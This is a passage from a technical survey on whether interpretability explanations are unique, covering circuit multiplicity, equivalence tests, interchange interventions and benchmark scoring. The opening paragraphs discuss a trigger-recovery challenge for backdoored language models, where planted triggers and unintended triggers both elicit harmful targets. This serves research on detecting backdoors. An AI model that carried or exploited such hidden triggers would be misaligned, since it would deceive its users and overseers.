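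Most entrants had a REASR close to 1, which even simple searches that did not use the model's internals could reach. The differences among the leading entries must therefore have come largely from recall, where the best score was at the level of chance. The winning team chose its guesses partly to suit the scoring. It could submit 20 for each target, and it discarded guesses that were too similar to one another because a varied set is more likely to overlap with a planted trigger.

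Maloyan and colleagues call the other working inputs unintended triggers. Whether they are wrong answers depends on what one wants to know. An unintended trigger shows as well as a planted one that the model can be made to produce a harmful output. But an investigator who wants to know what the attacker did needs the planted trigger, and a REASR of 0.987 gives no assurance that it has been found.

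Training a model to produce a target when given its trigger does not by itself stop other strings from producing the same target. Strict IIT addresses the corresponding problem in circuits by swapping the activations of components outside the circuit, which is practical because a small transformer has few of them. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all.

One team in the challenge proposed measuring how tightly a trigger has been planted by starting a search at the planted trigger and checking whether small changes to it produce the target more reliably. If they do, the planted trigger isn't the best answer among its neighbours. In the models from the challenge's development phase, searches easily found better strings than the planted ones. The organisers tried to correct this for the test phase. Searches then took longer to improve on the planted triggers, but often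 still succeeded.

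## How many explanations of one network pass the same tests?

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every possible explanation and count how many pass the usual tests, without needing a reference answer. Méloux and colleagues did this with small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is an MLP that computes XOR.

### Every explanation of an XOR network

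A circuit-first search looks for parts of the network that can each reproduce its behaviour on their own, then for ways to interpret each part as an algorithm. An algorithm-first search starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that act like its variables under interchange interventions.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that made no errors. They had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect minimal mappings across two candidate algorithms. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100%, and minimal if it contains no smaller mapping that works as well. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more test data could not have eliminated any of these explanations.

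A simpler network, built by hand, shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. It takes inputs A and B and computes

- h = A + B
- g = A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- output = h − 2g

| A, B | h | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To describe this network with logic gates, we have to turn the three values of h into "on" and "off". If 1 and 2 both count as on, h is an OR gate, g is an AND gate, and the output is "h and not g". We could also call the high values off and the low value on, which makes h a NOR gate and the output "neither h nor g". We can flip g in the same way, so two neurons already give four interpretations.

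Most readers would call these four the same explanation in different notation. In a circuit with five such neurons, flipping alone would multiply the count by 32, so 536 interpretations might reduce to about 17 that differ in more than notation.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. Suppose only h = 2 counts as on. Then h is an AND gate and the description fails, because h and g are both off for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different outputs. But if the network also had a third neuron that was on whenever at least one input was 1, the output would be "the third neuron and not g", and h could be read as either an OR gate or an AND gate. Those two interpretations differ on what h represents.

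Interchange interventions can still reject some algorithms. For example, XOR can also be computed as "A without B, or B without A", but the two hidden neurons above can't be doing this, since neither distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, though, more than one algorithm passed the test.

They treat the same algorithm in a different place in the network as a conflicting explanation, so they count the 159 mappings as 159 competing answers. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs would count two. The number of distinct answers therefore depends on when two explanations count as the same, which Sun and Toneva have tried to define precisely.

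The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When layer width increased from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the counts, probably because it left less unused capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in one part of a network that classifies digits, so the problem isn't limited to logic gates.

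*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that wider hidden layers lead to many more equivalent circuits in small MLPs. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits. If all the circuits in such a network contain the same pathway, a large circuit count would overstate how much they disagree.

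### Repeated searches in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head's query, key and value inputs count separately, so it has 2^32,491 possible circuits. Researchers instead run a discovery method many times, changing something that should not matter each time, and compare the results.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the prompt words were. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt has five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. They made four sets of prompts, each from a different frequency band, plus a mixed control set. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of each set, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

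The circuits looked quite different. Overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, it averaged 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and only 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

To see whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the kind of prompt they came from and by 73.3 points on the other kinds. Edges that had seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits'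 performance.

A test that never detects a difference would give the same result, so they also built a case where a difference exists. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copies a token from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

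Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, and edges again transferred well between frequency bands. They also took copying-task prompts from different bands and swapped a model's whole internal state at the final position between them. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. In two of those four, however, the swap worked best at the last layer, where the answer has mostly been computed already, so the result shows little about how those models computed it.

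The transfer test can also fail to tell different mechanisms apart. Suppose a network always runs two copying procedures in parallel, either of which would be enough. A circuit for either one would work on every prompt, so both circuits would transfer perfectly despite being different mechanisms. The two-rule networks don't cover this case, because each of their rules gives the right answer only after its own first token. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with independent pathways but don't demonstrate them.

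### Two accurate circuits with almost no shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name on every test example with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Over 20 such searches, the average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

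Chen and colleagues' own figures give some reason to doubt their conclusion that the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally. When they removed only the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the network could use the second circuit, but there is no evidence that it does.

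They also found a circuit of three edges, forming a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. On its own, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of the three edges in the full network breaks the chain, yet accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, so the edges must matter for something besides this chain. A very small circuit can therefore do most of a task on its own without being the path the full network depends on.

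### Changing the analyst's choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used the same task with GPT-2 small but varied the analyst's choices, such as the discovery objective, the type of ablation and the rule for deciding how many edges to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems generally work. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time.

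The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, about the same as for the pair that Chen and colleagues found. But here much of the low overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1%. Based on the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs. This is less than the 42% for random circuits, but still a lot for a document that regulators are supposed to rely on.

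### Right answers or the same mistakes?

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as a reply to Makou and colleagues. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which here measures how often two circuits are both right or both wrong on the same example, after correcting for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each answer 92 of 100 prompts correctly. If their errors are independent, we expect both to be right or both to be wrong on about 85 prompts, and kappa is 0. If they fail on the same eight prompts, kappa is 1.

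| | Makou and colleagues, copying task, four larger models | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the circuits | 80–97% | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Examples on which two circuits are both right or both wrong | 78–93% | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a frequency band, 0.15–0.27 between bands | 0.015 |
| Conclusion | Same computation | Not interchangeable |

The two studies largely agree on kappa. Makou and colleagues also found values near zero, even for circuits from the same frequency band, and took this to mean that errors vary from one extraction to the next. But they treat two circuits as the same if each gives the right answers on the other's prompts, while Mahale also expects the circuits to make the same mistakes.

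For accurate circuits, the first standard seems more reasonable. The four larger Pythia models answer at least 92.9% of the copying prompts correctly, so many of a circuit's errors arise because ACDC removed edges. Two damaged copies of one mechanism can easily fail on different prompts. We would expect a kappa near zero from these copies and from two separate mechanisms, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

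Many of the circuits in Mahale's comparison were inaccurate. A third of them had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. If being right means preferring the correct name to the other one, they performed at about chance, and two circuits that choose at random and independently also have a kappa of zero. Their disagreement therefore shows that some defensible settings produce circuits that don't explain the behaviour, not that the model has many mechanisms. The largest circuits are a better test. Their accuracy was up to 95% and their agreement up to 92%, with kappa still below 0.05, which is more like the result from Makou and colleagues.

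The choice of task is probably not the main reason the conclusions differ. Chen and colleagues used the same task as Mahale and consistently found accurate circuits, and Makou and colleagues found broad transfer on two quite different tasks.

All three studies compare circuits edge by edge, but many earlier studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five conditions this way, accuracy in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher than with those edges alone. This coarser test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete and hide differences between circuits.

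The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the test used to decide whether two circuits are the same, and from how accurate a circuit must be to be compared. None of the tests would show whether two accurate circuits use the same algorithm.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Exhaustive counting is possible again in a language model when limited to a small group of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had published a demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how many neurons such an effect needs, using separately chosen groups of 12 in three smaller models.

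Each question takes two steps to answer, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"), copied the values of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question, and checked whether the model now ranked "Simba" above "Scar". For each question, Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The table counts only questions where overwriting all 12 changed which answer ranked higher.

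| Model | Questions | Smallest subset that changes the answer | Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed the answer, so the selected neurons matter. But in more than half the cases, no single selected neuron was necessary.

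Two non-overlapping subsets need not be two mechanisms, however. Yavuz found that the effects of the neurons roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 lowers the model's preference for the right answer by one unit. If the model prefers that answer by 3.5 units, any four neurons are enough to change its answer. There are 495 subsets of four, and up to three of them can be chosen without overlap. If the model prefers the right answer by 6.5 units, changing its answer takes seven neurons. There are 792 subsets of seven, and any two of them overlap. Whether non-overlapping subsets exist therefore depends on the model's confidence, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

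The results are consistent with this. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's preference was weaker, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was stronger. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data.

In a second experiment, a group of neurons passed one common ablation test of importance and failed another, like the position edge in the compiled x-counting model. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied between questions.

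### What this means for a benchmark with one stored answer

Suppose a benchmark used the first of the two GPT-2 circuits as its reference, and a method returned the second. The second circuit would do the task perfectly, but only 7% of its edges would be in the reference, and it would contain only 8% of the reference's edges. We couldn't distinguish this result from a failure by its score.

Chen and colleagues criticize benchmarks built with Tracr and InterpBench, which they say assume a single correct explanation. However, their experiments use models trained on ordinary text, and none of these studies counted how many circuits an InterpBench model has.

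More than one explanation of an InterpBench model probably passes the same tests, because each model learns a single small task and has spare attention heads. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in wider networks and in those that learned only one task. The strictness loss should reduce the number, but the ablation results for the x-counting model suggest it doesn't always remove the contributions of components outside the circuit.

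Before releasing a benchmark, its builders could check whether more than one circuit passes its faithfulness test. For a very small model, they could list every circuit and count how many pass. If only one does, a single stored answer is fair to every method. If several do, the builders have to decide whether to accept them all or, as Méloux and colleagues discuss, adopt stricter criteria. In a larger model they can't count every passing circuit, but they could run a discovery method several times and test each result. Two equally accurate circuits with different edges would show that the stored answer is not the only one that passes.

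## When do two different answers count as the same?

Before we can count the correct answers for a system, we need a rule for when two answers are the same. Suppose a network takes a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 and decides whether each number appears exactly once, as in Sun and Toneva's task. The reference answer is "sort the list, subtract each number from the next, and check that every difference is 1". The table gives five tests from loosest to strictest, each with a different answer that passes it. Each answer except the last fails the test on the next row.

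| Test | A different answer that passes |
|---|---|
| 1. Same outputs on sampled inputs | Sort, subtract, and check that the differences are all equal |
| 2. Same outputs on all inputs | Count the different numbers and check that there are ten |
| 3. Same outputs under interchange interventions | Sort, mark each number odd or even, and check that the marks alternate (if researchers swap only the sorted list) |
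| 4. One answer refines the other | Work out each number's rank, move it there, subtract, and check that every difference is 1 |
| 5. Identical structure up to renaming | The reference program with other variable names |

The first three tests can compare an answer directly with the system. The last two compare it with a reference answer, so any mistake in the reference affects their results.

### Matching outputs

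The program that checks for equal differences is one of Sun and Toneva's six solutions, at least as their appendix summarises it. It gives the wrong answer for a list of ten 2s, whose differences are all 0. It fails on only ten of the 10 billion possible lists, so a test on a million random lists would miss the mistake 99.9% of the time. Sampling is still popular because it takes little compute and works on anything that runs. The 73% functional-equivalence figure for decompiled Tracr models appears to come from a test on sampled inputs.

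In hardware, too, a wrong answer can pass many tests. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model directs circuit-analysis tools to recover RTL. In one circuit, a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output but a sum of 512 contributed −512, because the circuit treated the sum as a signed ten-bit number. RTL that treated it as unsigned would pass every test in which the sum stayed below 512.

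A formal equivalence check connects two circuits to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for input values that make their outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exist, the circuits match for every possible input. Tang and colleagues proved such a match for all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest. These netlists have no storage elements, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs.

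The largest netlist has 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, which allow roughly 10²⁵⁰ different inputs. It adds up 13 products, and multiplication is hard for ordinary solvers. RTLREX therefore built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the original gates but arranged the final addition as explicit adders. A solver proved that the original matched the intermediate circuit, and algebra proved that the intermediate circuit matched the recovered RTL. The algebra rewrites gates as arithmetic. A half adder's sum output is a + b − 2ab and its carry output is ab, so

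sum + 2 × carry = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

The standard procedure for these proofs, with limits of up to two minutes per tool, settled 18 of the 30 netlists, and the other 12 needed additional methods. A solver that runs out of time has proved nothing, so RTLREX reports the result as unknown. The check in the published version of an earlier tool, WolFEx, is closer to sampling than to proof because, according to Tang and colleagues, it reports a match if it finds no counterexample within its time limit.

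Even a complete proof of equivalence is weak evidence that an answer explains anything. A four-bit multiplier has 256 possible inputs, so a table with 256 entries is exactly equivalent to "y = a × b". Tang and colleagues therefore use two criteria. Criterion V requires valid RTL that is exactly equivalent to the original, so a lookup table passes. Criterion H also requires the RTL to express its computation in terms of whole words or fields, which a reviewer judges by reading the code. Given 100 functions as complete truth tables, RTLREX satisfied V on all of them but H on only 80. For the other 20, it produced Boolean formulas for individual bits.

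Three borderline answers came from a comparison agent without RTLREX's special tools. Each did proper arithmetic in its main computation, but overrode the result for specific inputs listed in the code. All three satisfied V and failed H. Failing them on H seems right if the goal is to understand the circuit, even though the exceptions matched the circuit's actual behavior.

Output matching also needs to know which input is which, and a flat netlist may not preserve this. Narayanan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, compare small pieces of logic with a library in a form that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. For an arithmetic unit that can do several operations, they ask a solver whether some control code makes it behave like a given library part:

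there is a code c such that, for all A and B, unit(A, B, c) = part(A, B)

The same unit can match an adder under one code and a subtractor under another. Both labels are then true, so a benchmark that stores only one would penalise a correct answer.

We cannot use equivalence checking to determine where one module ends and another begins, as the half adder and comparator showed, or to choose among the many explanations of a small XOR network.

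### Matching under interventions

Interchange interventions should reject the counting answer if the network sorts and has no internal value that acts like a count of different numbers. The test needs access to the network's internals and many extra runs. It usually covers only a sample of the possible swaps, so it can miss rare cases, just as comparing sampled outputs can.

A lookup table also passes this test, because it describes the whole network as one step from input to output. There are no intermediate variables to swap, so the test only compares outputs. A high IIA therefore means more when an answer makes more claims about the network's internals.

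Interventions can also fail to distinguish answers that do make such claims. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces an internal value with its value on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that neither causal scrubbing nor IIA directly checks whether the steps of an interpretation match the steps of the network, citing a 2023 analysis of causal scrubbing by Scheurer and colleagues.

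A made-up case shows how two interpretations can tie. A network receives a whole number x from −2 to 2 and outputs "yes" for −2 and 2. One interpretation is that it squares x and checks whether the result is greater than 1. Another is that it takes the absolute value and makes the same check. Under both, 2 and −2 are interchangeable, as are 1 and −1, so causal scrubbing makes the same replacements for both and gives them the same score. IIA ties too, because the two algorithms give the same output after every swap. Both ties hold even if the network's internal value for x = 2 is plainly 4, as squaring would give.

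Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms that look at the internal values. They require two translations: α turns the network's activations into the interpretation's symbols, and γ turns symbols back into activations. The axioms say that, on nearly all inputs,

- the network's translated state after each step equals the interpretation's state after the same steps;
- each single step of the interpretation gives the right next state when it starts from the network's translated state;
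- the network's output stays the same if the interpretation replaces all steps up to some point;
- the output also stays the same if the interpretation replaces any single step.

Checking each step separately isn't enough because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. We can estimate the error rates from a sample of inputs, so checking the axioms takes little computation once the translations exist. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They concluded that the transformer first parses the formula into clauses and then tries different assignments of true and false.

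In the squaring example, a translation that maps the activation 4 to the number 4 supports squaring. But an analyst who favoured the absolute value could choose a translation that maps 4 to 2, and the absolute-value interpretation would also satisfy the axioms. The axioms rule out more interpretations than IIA does only if something limits the choice of translation.

### When almost any algorithm fits

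Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* how serious this problem is for interchange interventions. They study alignment maps, which reversibly transform all the values in a layer. Researchers then swap some of the transformed values and reverse the transformation before the network continues.

The choice of map can change the result even for the two-input network from the first section. The hypothesis that h₁ stood for the first input and h₂ for the second had an IIA of 81.25%, because each hidden value mixed the two inputs. But we can separate them again:

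- first input = (0.5h₁ − 0.05h₂) / 0.2225
- second input = (0.45h₂ − 0.05h₁) / 0.2225

If we swap these quantities instead of h₁ and h₂ in the same network, all 32 swaps agree and the IIA is 100%. This map is linear, and the new result makes sense because the layer carries both inputs. The first test checked whether each input had its own hidden value.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network fits any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden values, so the layer loses no information. Another is that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some set of hidden values. Their definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

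The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a network sorts, its hidden values still differ for every input list, so a complicated enough map can use them to count the different numbers in the list. After a swap, the map can return whatever hidden values produce the output the counting algorithm requires. The counting answer then passes even though the map does the counting rather than the network.

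Experiments support this. With powerful maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% IIA for indirect object identification on untrained language models with random weights. They also found good matches for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. On a separate task, earlier research had found the first layer of a small network easier to match than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more complex maps. The map needed for a perfect match did become simpler as training progressed.

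Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, and most published work uses them. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some of it is stored in other ways. A correct answer could then fail because the network encodes a variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. In practice, researchers could fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. A similar IIA there would show that the result depends on the map rather than on what the network learned.

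Sun and Toneva reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They prove that if nothing fixes the level of detail or the permitted maps, any two models with the same outputs count as having the same interpretation. One part of the proof uses circuits that each have an unused variable. A single real number can encode a list of real numbers, roughly by interleaving their digits, so we can pack all of one circuit's variables into the other's unused variable. That variable then technically contains the first circuit's computation, but it doesn't explain anything about how the second circuit works.

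### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva's own definition starts with a fixed class of permitted maps. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation describes accurately under one of those maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

To judge whether two interpretations are approximately equivalent, we need a distance between them. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of networks that implement the first and second interpretations. For each network in I₁, we measure the distance to the nearest network in I₂, and then do the same from I₂ to I₁. The largest of these distances is the distance between the interpretations. It is zero if the sets are identical, and large if even one network fits the first interpretation but is far from every network that fits the second.

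Vague interpretations have large sets of implementations. The extreme case is "the network somehow produces these outputs", which fits every network that does so. Sun and Toneva call the width of the set, meaning the greatest distance between two of its members, interpretive compression. It appears in a bound that they prove:

distance between interpretations ≤ width of I₁ + width of I₂ + difference between the models' hidden representations + error terms

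Similar hidden representations are therefore good evidence of similar interpretations only if both interpretations are fairly specific. A second bound implies that if the representations differ by more than the error terms allow, the interpretations must differ too.

Nobody can list all implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity. It compares two models without anyone having to describe what either does:

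1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour.
2. Measure how different two variants are by how badly a linear map predicts the hidden representations of one from those of the other, taking the worse direction.
3. Add a point if two variants of the first model are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model.
4. Repeat step 3 with the models exchanged.
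5. After n rounds with s points in total, compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, their variants should be interchangeable, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. s/n and the congruity then both average 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to the other model's variants, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they are closer 75% of the time, the congruity is 0.5.

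The formula can also give 1 for the wrong reason. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, while the second model's are spread widely around them in all directions. Step 3 then always adds a point and step 4 never does, so s/n is 1 and the congruity is perfect, even though no variant of one model could be mistaken for a variant of the other. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal this.

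Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on their six programs for the ten-number task. They used the InterpBench training method to make 100 networks for each program, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, so the score reflected the sorting step they share. Whether 0.43 should count as the same answer depends on whether one cares how the network checks the list after sorting it.

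In this test, all the networks for a program were trained towards the same compiled transformer, which could make their representations similar for reasons other than the algorithm. A second test avoids this by using language models that other researchers had trained separately. Earlier analyses had found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one in Pythia models of various sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

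The method avoids interpretation but still requires identifying unimportant components. For the language models, Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to do this and altered the attention heads outside them. They argue that it is enough to find components that are individually unimportant, which is easier than finding a whole circuit. However, components that back each other up can each look unimportant, and altering them together would produce a variant that works differently.

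A third experiment, which had no known answer to check against, compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. This pattern is plausible, but it doesn't show that the two processes share an algorithm.

To score a method's written answer this way, a benchmark would first have to build networks that implement the answer. That is practical for a RASP program, which Tracr can compile, but not for a list of edges, which specifies only where the computation happens.

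### Coarser and finer answers

The fourth test checks whether one answer becomes the other when we join groups or drop variables. For partitions, we only need the table of overlaps between the reference modules and the recovered groups. For algorithms, we have to supply the map from the finer version to the coarser one and check that interventions still agree.

Coarsening a correct answer is fairly safe. Sun and Toneva prove that an interpretation of an interpretation also describes the original network, with an error no larger than the sum of the two interpretations' errors. If the reference matches the network's outputs to within 0.01 and a coarser answer matches the reference to within 0.01, the coarser answer matches the network to within 0.02. The proof assumes that the coarser answer passes the intervention check and doesn't just use vaguer words.

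The same guarantee does not hold for finer answers, because the added detail might be false. In the InterpBench model whose reference assigns each step to a whole layer, an answer that names any one of the layer's heads refines the reference, even if that head does nothing. A benchmark that accepts finer answers must therefore separately test the added detail against the system.

If two answers count as the same whenever one is a coarser version of the other, extreme answers pass in both directions. Every partition is a coarser version of the one that leaves each gate in its own group, and every program becomes a lookup table if we drop all the variables between its input and output. Requiring only that two answers share a common refinement is also too weak. Sun and Toneva show that any two models with the same outputs are both coarse versions of a third, which runs them side by side and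 averages the results, so a program that sorts and one that counts would be the same answer whenever their outputs matched.

The case for treating two answers as the same is much stronger if each is an abstraction of the other. Sun and Toneva prove that the two interpretations are then equivalent under their definition, provided that combining a permitted map with the maps between the answers always gives another permitted map. Without this condition, a very complicated translation between the answers could bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues found.

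### Same structure, different names

Under the strictest test, two answers count as the same only if they differ in nothing but names and irrelevant ordering. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) presents Codealign, a tool that automates a version of this test for neural decompilers, which are language models that turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Codealign matches two instructions if they do the same operation, their inputs match in order, and they run under matching conditions. In one example, a "for" loop and a "while" loop match completely despite different layout and variable names.

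If Codealign matches two functions completely, they almost always do the same thing. The main exception is the order of side effects, since it would match a function that prints A and then B with one that prints B and then A. But Codealign rejects many correct answers, such as x + x when the reference has 2 × x, because the operations differ.

In *Faultless*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) measured how often this strictness causes equivalent code to be missed. They paired functions with the output of a conventional decompiler, which should be equivalent to the original apart from occasional decompiler errors. On unoptimised code, Codealign recognised only 4% to 7% of the pairs as equivalent, depending on how it treated names. Their newer tool, Faultless, recognised 51%.

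Faultless runs the original and decompiled functions on symbols instead of particular numbers and builds a formula for each result. A solver checks whether the formulas can ever differ. The functions must return the same values, leave the same contents in memory and make equivalent calls to other functions. Names can change, but only one-to-one. If the original calls func1(0) and func2(0), a decompiler may rename them foo and bar in either order, but it can't call both foo. For loops, Faultless proves that the starting values match and that any pass that begins with matching values also ends with them.

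These tools can do things that the tests for neural networks can't. A successful proof covers all inputs, apart from known gaps such as the order of side effects, whereas interchange interventions usually cover a sample. Faultless took less than a second on 90% of functions in one dataset. Codealign can also show which parts of a wrong answer are right. In one example, a decompiled function should return the highest score in a list but returns the last one. Codealign matches the instructions that walk through the list and free the memory, but not the faulty comparison. Two standard similarity scores for the same function, 0.595 and 0.905, don't show where the mistake is.

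The tools work because both answers are code in the same language. They can't check whether a program describes a network, because a network's weights aren't code in that language. But a checker modeled on them could compare a recovered RASP program with its source. RASP lacks the loops and pointers that cause much of the difficulty in C.

A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When Dramko and colleagues compared Faultless with unit tests, it could not prove equivalence for 81 functions that passed the tests, but it accepted only six that failed them, and one of those six failed only because the test was faulty. They also examined 30 pairs that Faultless had rejected in the first experiment. In four, the conventional decompiler had changed the function's behaviour, so the rejection was correct and the assumed reference was wrong.

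They then used Faultless to score the language model GPT-5.5 as a decompiler. On unoptimised code, Faultless judged 78.6% of the model's functions equivalent to the conventional decompiler's output but only 56.5% equivalent to the original source, although both references are supposed to describe the same compiled function. The scores differed because GPT-5.5's code usually followed the structure of the decompiler's output more closely than that of the source, which made equivalence easier to prove.

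## Which scoring rule should a benchmark use?

A benchmark can compare each answer with one reference, or with several and use the best match. It can accept any answer that passes an equivalence test, or score behaviour without a reference. It can also include only cases with a single correct answer, or report a strict score alongside a tolerant one.

The half adder and comparator are small enough to try all of these rules. Synthesis left them with three gates: an XOR, an AND and a NOT. Suppose the tool kept the half adder's XOR, so that the reference groups it with the AND, and three methods submit these answers:

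- **Designer's grouping:** XOR + AND, and NOT (a half adder and an inverter).
- **Other valid grouping:** AND, and XOR + NOT (an AND gate and an XNOR circuit).
- **Wrong grouping:** XOR, and AND + NOT. No wire joins the AND to the NOT, and they have no input in common.

| Scoring rule | Designer's | Other valid | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI against one reference | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Best NMI over three references | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
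| Whole netlist equivalent to the original | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every group is a known part | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No reference: wires between groups (fewer is better) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No reference: total inputs to the groups (fewer is better) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Only netlists with one answer | No score | No score | No score |
| Strict and tolerant NMI together | 1 and 1 | 0.27 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.27 |

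### Matching one reference

Once a reference exists, matching against it takes little effort and no further judgement. It is the right rule when someone wants the designer's own modules, for example to compare a chip with its documentation. Research on decompilers relies on it heavily. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* that 89 of 116 machine-learning studies supported their claims by matching items against a reference. Tests that run the recovered code were much rarer. They also write that decompilation generally can't recover the unique original source.

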